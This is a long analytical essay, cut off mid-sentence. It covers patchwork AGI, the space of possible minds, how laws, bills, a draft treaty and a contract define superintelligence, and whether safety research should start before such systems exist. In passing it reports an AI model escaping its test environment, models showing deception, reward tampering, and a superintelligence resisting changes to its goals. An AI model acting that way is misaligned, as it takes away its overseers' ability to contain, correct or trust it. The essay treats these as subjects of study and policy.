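A network of AIs might amount to AGI even if no individual AI does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this possibility "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Their example is a financial report that a group of agents can produce together, although none of them could produce it alone. One agent finds company filings and market news, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. A fourth hands out the work and writes the summary.

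The economic argument is that a top model is too expensive for most jobs. A business that needs to sort invoices will buy a cheaper system that does it well enough. The market then fills with specialized systems, and software sends each task to the right one. Common standards for communication between agents make this easier. As more agents join, the network can do more, until at some point it can do everything people routinely do, and AGI would then be a "state of affairs" rather than a machine.

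Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles Drexler's picture, but their emphasis differs because they worry that nobody would notice the change. A company that trains a single powerful model can test it before release, but no one is responsible for testing a market. The change might be gradual, or it might be sudden if someone introduces better software for assigning tasks. Some members of the network could be people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow jobs.

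To detect a patchwork AGI, they suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. This test is sensible but takes a lot of computing. To apply it to the Navier–Stokes agents, somebody would have to give a single agent as much computing as the group used and see whether it also found the proof. They would also have to decide what counts as a single agent. Many current models can search, read documents and run code, so one of them could probably do all four jobs in the financial example.

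The bigger difficulty is that a patchwork needs members with different strengths, and Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial. The "analyst" and the "researcher" may be the same model with different instructions, and the gain usually comes from working in parallel. Prunty and colleagues estimated capability profiles for AI systems and found that systems from different families tended to be weak at the same things. A hundred agents with poor long-term memory can keep better notes than one, but together they still don't have a good long-term memory.

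Tomašev and colleagues also relied on the limits of individual agents. In December 2025 they wrote that most models could complete only software tasks that would take a person less than about three hours. Jobs like the conversion of Bun suggest that this limit has since risen considerably. As individual agents improve, one of them becomes more likely to reach AGI before any network does. Genewein and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, also apply the idea to the next step, in which a network of AGIs becomes a superintelligence. That version doesn't depend on gaps in the members' abilities.

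### The space of possible minds

All these schemes classify systems that somebody has already thought of. A more ambitious approach is to ask what minds are possible at all, as the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman did in "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984). According to the summary in Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman rejected the idea of a sharp line between things with minds and things without them. He also rejected a smooth scale from one to the other, because the space has many gaps. For instance, there may be nothing halfway between a program that keeps a record of past events and one that doesn't. He wanted researchers to study how systems resemble and differ from one another, instead of arguing about which ones have minds.

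Yampolskiy described the space of possible minds mathematically by treating minds as programs. He argues that if the physical brain produces the mind, then a brain can be accurately simulated, and the simulation is software. The space of minds is then the set of all programs that would behave intelligently if they had a suitable body.

This makes the set countable, which means that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every program is a finite string of zeros and ones, so a list of all such strings in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on) includes every program. The minds are some of the strings on that list. The set of minds is also infinite, because one can take any mind and make a copy that has also memorised the number 1, another that has memorised the number 2, and so on without end.

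*Artificial Fun* (2016) reports Yampolskiy's conclusion that minds are theoretically immortal, because each corresponds to a number and numbers can't be destroyed. This is true of the program as an abstract object, but a running mind could still be switched off.

*Artificial Fun* also argues that most possible minds must be more intelligent than human ones, because human minds can carry out only a limited number of algorithms while the number of possible minds is unlimited. This doesn't follow, because the set of minds *less* intelligent than people is infinite too. Giving a dim mind a different number to memorise makes a different mind, and there is no limit to the numbers. When two sets are both countably infinite, neither contains "most" of the members in any straightforward sense, just as it makes no sense to ask whether most whole numbers are even.

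The minds on the list also can't all be equally likely to be picked, just as the environments in the Legg-Hutter score can't all have equal weight, so someone has to choose the probabilities. Halving the probability with each extra bit of program length would favour the shortest programs that count as minds, and those are probably not very intelligent.

We can still infer, more modestly, that a mind picked at random will probably be unlike ours, unless the chances are concentrated on minds like ours. Human minds have much in common, including the same kind of brain, the same evolutionary history and a childhood among other people. A mind without that background might have no fear of death and no interest in company. Drexler would go further, because he thinks minds are only one part of a larger space of intelligent systems. A superhuman translation service, for example, might have nothing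 that anyone would call a mind.

AI companies train language models to predict text that people wrote, which rewards a model for following how people reason, argue and tell stories. This should draw the models from a small region of the space of possible minds, fairly close to human minds, rather than at random from the whole space. In Turing tests, judges often took GPT-4.5 for a person, which is consistent with this.

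Genewein and colleagues discuss a stronger hypothesis, that models trained on human writing may be unable to form truly new concepts. They call this limit the "abstraction barrier". They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, and think it very unlikely that it could arrive at general relativity. If they are right, models trained on human writing might have superhuman speed and memory but still think only in human concepts. The recent mathematical proofs don't settle this, because people had already supplied the concepts used to state the problems.

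A system can produce humanlike output without having a humanlike mind. ELIZA fooled nearly a quarter of judges into thinking it was human with a few simple rules. Language models have a very different pattern of strengths from people. They can also have thousands of exact copies, a situation no human mind has ever faced.

Human text is also becoming a smaller part of training. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, which often use artificial tasks with rewards for success, have begun to need more computing power than text prediction. Those stages reward any method that works, even one a person would not think of. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and developed its style by playing against itself rather than by imitating people.

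## Superintelligence defined in laws, treaties and contracts

Researchers can leave a definition of superintelligence vague and argue about the hard cases, but a court has to decide them. If a law bans superintelligence, someone has to determine whether a particular machine is superintelligent, and its developers may go to prison if it is. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, notes that the choice of terms can affect how well a law can be enforced. Since 2025, politicians, campaigners and companies have written several definitions for legal use that cover very different machines.

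Three cases show how far apart the definitions are. The first is an ordinary spam filter, which learns from emails people have marked as junk. The second is GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two leading models of late 2026. The third is a hypothetical system that does essentially every kind of mental work much better than any human expert, and so meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

### The executive order on "Super Intelligence"

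On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order applies to letters, websites, reports and similar documents, but does not change statutes or existing regulations and contracts. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he then held a poll on his social network, in which nearly two-thirds of about 50,000 voters preferred "super intelligence" to "superior intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out before the signing that the new name was already a technical term for something else.

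The order justifies the name by citing the abilities of "today's frontier systems" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But it adopts the existing definition of AI in US law, which does not depend on those abilities. That definition covers any machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment.

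A spam filter counts as "Super Intelligence" even if it works badly, because the definition doesn't depend on how well a system works. People set the filter's objective, which is to keep junk out of the inbox. The filter predicts whether each message is junk and decides where to put it, which changes a virtual environment. The statute adds that AI systems build models from what they perceive and then, in GovInfo's copy, "use model inference to formulate options for information or action". A filter that has learned which words are common in junk mail does this too. One that only blocks addresses somebody typed in probably falls outside the definition, because it has no model.

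Astra and the hypothetical system qualify just as easily. The statute covers any system that *can* work towards "human-defined objectives", including a system that also has goals of its own.

The order does not change which systems any law applies to, as the law firm Wiley points out in its client alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026), the practical problem is that organisations now have to manage two vocabularies. A company that sells spam filters to the government might read "SI" in an agency's guidance and "AI" in its contract and in state law, and have to work out whether the difference matters, though it usually won't.

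The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". That period ended on November 28. Giella's article of December 6 still gives only the borrowed definition and mentions no replacement, though Kratsios could have submitted a draft without publishing it. A definition that set a real threshold of ability would make most of the agencies' new usage wrong, but repeating the definition of AI would put the confusion between the two terms into law.

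The day after the order, California Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". He called the rebranding "bullshit", according to IBTimes UK's *Newsom Fires Back at Trump's AI Rebrand* (2026). Trump has described people who still use the old term as "the enemy", but Giella found both terms in use on federal websites. The State Department's page for Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains, describes it as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

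Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, guaranteed in December that Congress would not call AI "SI" from next year. He made an exception for a frontier language model "close to" or at "the high bar of super intelligence". This exception is closer to what researchers mean by superintelligence, although "close to" would include systems that fall short of it, and he didn't say where the bar is.

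### Two bills in Congress

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Under it, the Department of Energy would test the most advanced AI systems. Their bill defines artificial superintelligence by three conditions, and a system has to meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can work on its own for long periods, in open-ended settings, towards broad goals.
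- It matches or exceeds people across most domains or tasks.
- It could change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

A year later, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, set out two tests, and a system that meets either one counts as superintelligence. The cognition test covers a system that matches or exceeds "human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The disempowerment test covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

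The two bills are worded similarly, but the later one covers much more. A machine that matched people at most tasks and never altered itself would meet the later bill's cognition test but not the Hawley-Blumenthal definition. The later bill's phrase "a broad range" is also easier to satisfy than "most".

The verb "match" lowers the threshold further. Matching people is roughly what researchers require of an AGI, and most also require it across nearly all abilities. The cognition test could therefore cover an AGI, or a system that many researchers would not call one. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as covering AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains", which is a higher threshold than the one in the sponsors' wording.

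A prosecutor would have a decent case that the bill's definition covers Astra. The model does better than most people at mathematics, science questions and programming, and a court could reasonably call that a broad range. Its poor long-term memory might not exempt it, because a broad range can have gaps. The phrase about easy modification also helps the prosecutor, because OpenAI's own memory features greatly improve Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and switching on a feature the company already sells is surely an easy modification. The defence would ask which humans the bill means, because Astra compares much less well with the best expert in each field than with an average adult.

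The answer would matter because people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

The bill would pause development of advanced AI until the agency had rules in place, and it would make superintelligence illegal. If the leading models already meet the cognition test, the ban covers them and the pause applies to much less. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't see it as a ban on today's best models. He and Sanders could raise the threshold by writing "greatly exceed" and "virtually all domains". But the ban would then permit an AGI that could do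 AI research. Such a machine might build a superintelligence before anyone could stop it, so a low threshold makes sense if the aim is to stop well short of that danger.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Deception is the hardest to use as a legal test. Even ELIZA convinced some judges in Turing tests that it was human, so a workable law would have to specify what kind of deception counts.

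### A petition, a draft treaty and a contract

The Statement on Superintelligence, a petition published in October 2025, sets the highest bar based on ability. It concerns AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, a definition that excludes Astra. Its tens of thousands of signatories want nobody to develop such a system until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

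A petition can leave details to lawmakers, and this one leaves them the large problem of deciding which unfinished systems the ban would cover. The signatories want to prohibit *development*, which starts long before there is a finished system to compare with humans, so an inspector would have to judge what a half-trained model was going to become.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues tried to fill in those details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, and they drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Their introduction describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The treaty text instead defines it by a potential consequence, as an AI able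 to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The treaty's test of destruction is narrower than the Sanders-Casar bill's test of disempowerment. A machine that could seize control of every government but could not kill everyone would meet the bill's test but not the treaty's. The treaty does not rely on its definition alone, since it also prohibits any new training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.

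OpenAI and Microsoft faced a similar problem because their contract gave Microsoft rights that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. An earlier agreement reportedly tied AGI to profits. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under that version, Greg Brockman's personal belief that the company has reached AGI would not have been enough to change Microsoft's rights.

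The announcement did not define AGI, so the panel would have had to choose among definitions that researchers still dispute. The companies reduced their dependence on the panel's decision by setting dates. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless. Two companies can settle for dates because they are only dividing money and technology, but a date is not much use to a government that wants to know whether a machine is dangerous.

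The table shows how each text would treat the three cases.

| Text | Spam filter | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hypothetical system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not covered | Unclear | Covered if it also works alone for long periods and could modify itself |
| Sanders-Casar, cognition test | Not covered | Arguably covered | Covered |
| Sanders-Casar, disempowerment test | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered, but hard to prove |
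| Statement on Superintelligence | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Draft treaty, definition | Not covered | Probably not covered | Probably covered, but hard to prove |
| Draft treaty, training limit | Not covered | Almost certainly over the limit | Over the limit, unless training becomes far more efficient |
| OpenAI-Microsoft contract, 2025 version | Not AGI | For the panel to decide | Presumably AGI |

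### Capability, consequence and proxy tests

A capability test classifies a system by what it can do, a consequence test by what it could cause, and a proxy test by something easier to measure that tends to correlate with its capabilities or effects. The three tests misclassify systems in different ways.

Regulators can apply a capability test before anyone gets hurt, by setting the system tasks. They need a list of tasks, a group of people to compare it with and a margin by which it must outperform them, so lawyers will end up arguing over the same points as researchers who dispute definitions. The test also requires the system to do its best. A company that wants a high score for its advertising will spend months improving the software around its model, but it has a strong reason not to if a high score would make the model illegal. The test also comes late, because the system must already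 exist. This is presumably part of why the Sanders-Casar bill provides for destroying superintelligences.

A consequence test is closer to what people fear. It ignores abilities that don't matter to the danger, so a machine that could overthrow governments would count even if it couldn't write well. But it is hard to prove that a machine meets the test. The only conclusive evidence would be a machine destroying humanity, which nobody can safely test and which would leave no court to consider the evidence. A machine that has never tried may still be able to do it.

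The result also depends on the rest of the world. A system that could take over poorly defended computer networks might be unable to once their owners repaired them, even though the system itself had not changed. The same system might be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous once somebody connected it to the internet. Inspectors can test for parts of the feared ability, such as breaking into computers or resisting being switched off, but they are then testing capabilities again.

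This is why Scher and colleagues' treaty would regulate the activities that come before a superintelligence. They aim to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would not restrict a simple spam filter that learned from a million emails, which might need a few billion operations, about a trillionth of the lower threshold.

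Counting operations is practical because a developer can estimate the total before training starts and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips. The draft prohibits anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, sixteen would take about a week to reach the lower threshold, above which training must be monitored, and two years to reach the upper one, above which it is banned. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule much more easily than the ban.

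The numbers are guesses. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets its threshold for an "advanced" system at 10^26, a hundred times the treaty's limit. The gap is partly reasonable, because exceeding the bill's threshold leads to an evaluation, while the treaty forbids exceeding its limit at all.

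A fixed threshold also weakens over time. Suppose better algorithms and data halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a legal run of 10^24 operations could do what takes 8 × 10^24 today, twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Such research is much harder to police than chips, because a researcher can have an idea without buying hardware, and the draft relies on measures such as interviews and whistleblowers.

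Training limits also don't cover abilities that come from running existing models in new ways. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from about 10,000 agents working together, and adding a thousand more would not have required training a new model. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use chips after training, as the treaty proposes, and decide which uses are dangerous.

All of these precursor rules stop some harmless work. A limit on operations can't by itself distinguish a model that will only fold proteins from a general-purpose one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, end the United States' lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think the treaty is still worth it because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million would probably reject the treaty even if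 its definition were improved.

A proxy can also be used just to decide whom to test. In the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the amount of computing determines which developers must submit to evaluation, and the evaluators then look at what the system can do. This exempts the makers of spam filters without treating every large model as a superintelligence. But the evaluators examine a finished model, so this approach works only if the model is safe to keep during the evaluation.

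## Arguments for and against studying systems that do not exist yet

Proposed laws and treaties to ban superintelligence rely on claims about a machine that nobody has examined. Some people think these claims are too speculative to deserve much research, let alone a ban. Others think that by the time such a machine exists, it may be too late to do anything about it.

### The case for starting early

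The futurist approach means studying AI systems before they exist. The usual argument for it has four premises:

- Somebody may build a superintelligence.
- Its effects could be irreversible.
- Working out how to make it safe will take a long time.
- There may be little warning before it arrives.

If all four are true, people who wait for a system to test may run out of time, so some of the work has to start before one exists.

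The first premise is modest. The publisher's description of Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* mentions conjectures that human-level AI would arrive in the next 20 to 200 years, a range so wide that it is hardly a prediction. Bostrom supported the second premise in his 2014 book, arguing that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent people from changing them, so they might not get a second attempt.

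The last two premises support the conclusion only in combination. If safety research takes 15 years and people get 5 years' warning, they need to start 10 years before the warning comes, but if the research takes 3 years, they can wait for the warning. Stuart Russell argues by analogy that if astronomers found an asteroid that would hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would call it too early to work on deflecting it. The analogy slightly favors starting early, because the astronomers have already seen the asteroid.

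Some evidence from other technologies suggests that safety is hard to add late. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of the early internet, which was much less secure than it could have been because its designers mostly ignored security. It also cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimates that about 75% of safety-critical decisions are made early in a system's development. But engineers at that stage already have a design to work from, so the figure is less useful to someone writing in 2015 about a machine that might arrive in 2040.

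Yampolskiy wanted the early work to become a new field, "AI safety engineering", which his 2015 summary of the book places at the intersection of computer security and AI. He argued against machine ethics, the project of building machines that make moral judgements. In the interview *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, he told Luke Muehlhauser that designers should treat an AI as a product and ask whether it strictly follows its formal specification. For example, a military drone might find possible targets by itself, but a person would decide whether to fire. The book covers how to confine a superintelligence to a sealed computer, how to communicate with it safely, and how machines might tamper with their own rewards.

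He told Muehlhauser that he saw no permanent, completely safe option, and that confinement and safety engineering would at best delay the trouble. He had more hope for publicity, because researchers who understood the danger might put less effort into building AGI. He wrote a book to publicize the danger because "most people don't read research papers".

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even people who accept all four premises face what Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the dilemma of control. People can easily change a technology early in its life, when they can't yet foresee its effects on society, but it is hard to change once those effects are obvious. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the first half of his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

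In 1900, for example, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but hardly anyone could have predicted smog or suburbs. By 1970 people knew about both, but millions had bought houses they could reach only by car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology gets harder to control partly because groups form that have an interest in keeping it.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could still correct after making a mistake, rather than to get better at predicting. This is sensible advice about cars, but it is hard to apply to superintelligence. If the second premise is right, nobody could correct a superintelligence with the wrong goals, so people would have to make every correction at the stage when they know least.

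*Radical Optionality* proposes a compromise in which governments would now build the capacity to oversee advanced AI but put off many decisions about how to use it. The proposal assumes that there is a real possibility that AI will change the world as much as the industrial revolution did within ten years, and that nobody yet knows what such systems will be able to do.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

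The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to the step from "this may happen" to "we must prepare for it". In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised the way people discussed nanotechnology and human enhancement. They would start with a barely possible "if" and end with a "then" that demanded immediate action, forgetting that the "then" depended on the "if".

One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever stop people from ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder, but not to tell someone who doubts today's research on ageing that they are complicit in murder. Another example comes from a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Patients could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute four years later, so the workshop's draft minutes suggested that they might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020 if progress continued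 at that rate. Nordmann thought that exponential curves like this made remote possibilities seem close.

In 2006 Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann replied that Bostrom was treating the lack of proof that something is impossible as a reason to take it seriously. With global warming, he said, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He thought ethical concern was a scarce resource, and that ethicists were wasting it on futures nobody had reason to believe in.

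The mistake Nordmann describes is common but avoidable. Someone who says "there is a 5% chance of this, so we should spend a little on it" is still treating it as a possibility, and so was Bostrom when he asked readers to consider one. Nordmann could fairly answer that nobody had any grounds for a number like 5%. That answer was stronger in 2007 than it is now, when AI systems pass Turing tests and prove famous theorems. One of his examples of an incredible future was human-level AI by 2050, which no longer seems incredible. But this is only one case, and his scepticism about immortality has held up much better.

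Worries about human extinction led to an international summit in 2023 and a Californian bill in 2024. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the narrower objection that this much concern should rest on an equally strong argument. It challenges recent versions of one of the two main arguments for concern, that advanced AI would seek power. This standard of proof seems right for a law that restricts what people can do, but a much weaker argument is enough to justify paying a few researchers to find out whether it works.

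### Whether it distracts from present harms

Some critics think talk of superintelligence distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that tells people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the critics argue that talent, funding and attention are limited.

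The claim about attention can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments, the first with 3,000 people in the United States, the second with 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third with 4,800 in the United States. Participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, or how much they would matter, though not every experiment asked all three.

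The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
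| Capability | 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It is adjusted here because the researchers tested many hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only one of the seven changes is significant, and it is a rise. The fall of 0.42 just misses the threshold and is the only sign of distraction, but it didn't appear again in the larger third study.

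This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. It is little evidence about funding, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, or about what regulators and researchers choose to work on. People can worry about both problems, but researchers have limited time, so working on one can take time away from the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looks at politics and finds the objection largely unsupported, noting, for example, that California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes. That shows that legislators can deal with both, but not how many more researchers would be studying biased software if nobody had worried about superintelligence.

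### Work without a system to test

Bostrom's 2014 book opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg so that they can raise an owl to help them. A few stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, and soon find that this is hard without one to practise on. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) concludes that money is being spent on forms of governance that nobody can design until the system exists.

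Reviewers of Yampolskiy's book disagreed about how useful such work could be. A reviewer for *CHOICE*, which advises academic libraries, was mainly interested in the theory of AI-complete problems and "highly recommended" the book. Peter (2015), an investor who reviewed it on his blog, had hoped for an analysis of which software approaches were most likely to work and didn't find one. He doubted that Yampolskiy had much experience writing useful code, because the book says that AIs will try to shrink their source code to run faster. He also dismissed the suggestion that AIs might keep people around for their psychokinetic powers.

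Some of the book is more relevant today than that review suggests, though its problems have carried over to real systems better than its solutions. Confinement is now a practical problem. OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment, and LawAI, a research institute, has partnered with a Washington think tank to discuss "recent AI agent containment failures". Checking an AI against a formal specification has proved less practical, because companies now train their models instead of programming them line by line, and nobody can write a complete specification of a good answer to an open question.

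The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people are nearsighted about time, so work on a distant threat may be aimed at the wrong problem, or may be much easier later with better tools. He thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he thought early work on choosing a direction or attracting more people could be worth ten times as much as it would be later. Some research also needs a head start because it has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, though he was unsure how many years it needs. By Ord's standard, Yampolskiy's book was better as publicity than as engineering, which is roughly the purpose Yampolskiy gave for it.

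Early work can also do harm. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that a safety technique may work on present systems and fail on more powerful ones, leaving people with a false sense of security.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't build policy around one speculative outcome. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the question. They put an AI takeover in this class, along with the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative because the asteroid was going to either hit or miss, and more measurements settled which. Nuclear war is different because no observation can show that its risk is zero.

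They also deny that there would be little warning, because an AI has to do well at less important decisions before a company lets it make important ones. A robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible would be sent back to the workshop the same day. They accept that an AI might behave well until it had gained power, and that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem.

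Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from whatever happens. Some of their proposed policies would help whether or not superintelligence is possible, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and creates a single point of failure. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions wouldn't gain much time.

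Their best example is software that finds security flaws. For years, free programs have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders now use them to repair systems before anyone attacks. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, but people recovered without banning the tools. They also concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience.

The example assumes that people can recover, which the second premise denies. Backups let a company restore a website, but they wouldn't help anyone restore a government after an AI had seized power. The asteroid example also partly supports the futurists. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 until they knew the risk, even though it might have been zero, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to fund more research on AI risks.

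In practice the two sides agree on a good deal. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on an online forum, rejects the premise that AI is a normal technology but accepts that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct, because an abnormal technology makes good defences even more important. The two sides disagree mainly about measures that would help in the future one side expects but do harm in the future the other expects. For example, releasing powerful models freely makes it harder for a few companies to dominate, but would make a superintelligence harder to control.

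### When preparation is worth its cost

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a simple argument for starting early. If the dangers are easy to avert, people lose little by starting early, and if they are difficult but possible to avert, people lose a lot by starting late. This leaves out the possibility that early work achieves nothing. A rough calculation shows how much that matters:

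net benefit = p × h × D − C

Here p is the chance that the system arrives, h is how much preparation lowers the chance of disaster if the system arrives, D is the cost of the disaster, and C is the cost of preparing. Suppose a research programme costs $10 billion and a disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output. Suppose the programme also cuts the chance of disaster, if the system arrives, from 10% to 9%, so h is 1 percentage point.

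At a 5% chance of arrival, the expected saving is 0.05 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $50 billion, well above the programme's cost. At 0.1%, the saving is $1 billion, which is less than the cost. The programme breaks even at 1%. The table shows the net benefit in billions of dollars for other values of h.

| Effect of early work on the chance of disaster | 5% chance of arrival | 0.1% chance of arrival |
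|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 1 point | +40 | −9 |
| Cuts it by 0.1 points | −5 | −9.9 |
| No effect | −10 | −10 |
| Raises it by 0.5 points | −35 | −10.5 |

The second row applies Ord's guess that early research may be worth a tenth of later research. That alone makes the programme a waste of money if superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving. The last row is the case of false security. Two people could therefore agree on the 5% chance and still disagree about whether to fund the programme. Much of the public argument is about p, but h matters just as much and is at least as hard to estimate.

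### Tiny probabilities and short timelines

The calculation is uncomfortable because a large enough D can make up for any p, however small. Some people count the loss of all future generations as part of the disaster. If that makes D a million times larger, the programme still comes out as worthwhile when the chance of arrival is one in ten million. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back an enormous reward tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can always promise enough to make handing it over look like a good bet.

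Hardly anyone would hand over the wallet, but it is hard to say which step of the calculation is wrong. One practical answer is that nobody can tell a one-in-ten-million chance from a one-in-ten-billion chance, though only the first would justify the programme. An equally tiny chance that the programme backfires could also cancel the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and reject the whole method for AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past data, and poker players can calculate their odds from the deck, but there are no past superintelligences to count and no precise model of one. Estimates of the risk often differ by factors of ten or more.

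The worry about tiny probabilities is much weaker if superintelligence may come soon. Suppose the chance of arrival within ten years is 50%. The original programme then saves an expected $500 billion, which justifies it without counting future generations. Someone who puts the chance at only 10% would still approve. The estimate may be badly wrong, but the dispute is then about ordinary probabilities rather than tiny ones.

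Short timelines also weaken the argument that safety research should start early because it takes a long time. If the research takes 15 years and the system arrives in 5, work started today would finish too late. Researchers would have to choose work that produces results quickly, even if it is less thorough.

In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to work out how much effort should go to an early arrival. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at human-level AI within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at the following 50 ("later"). His model multiplies three ratios:

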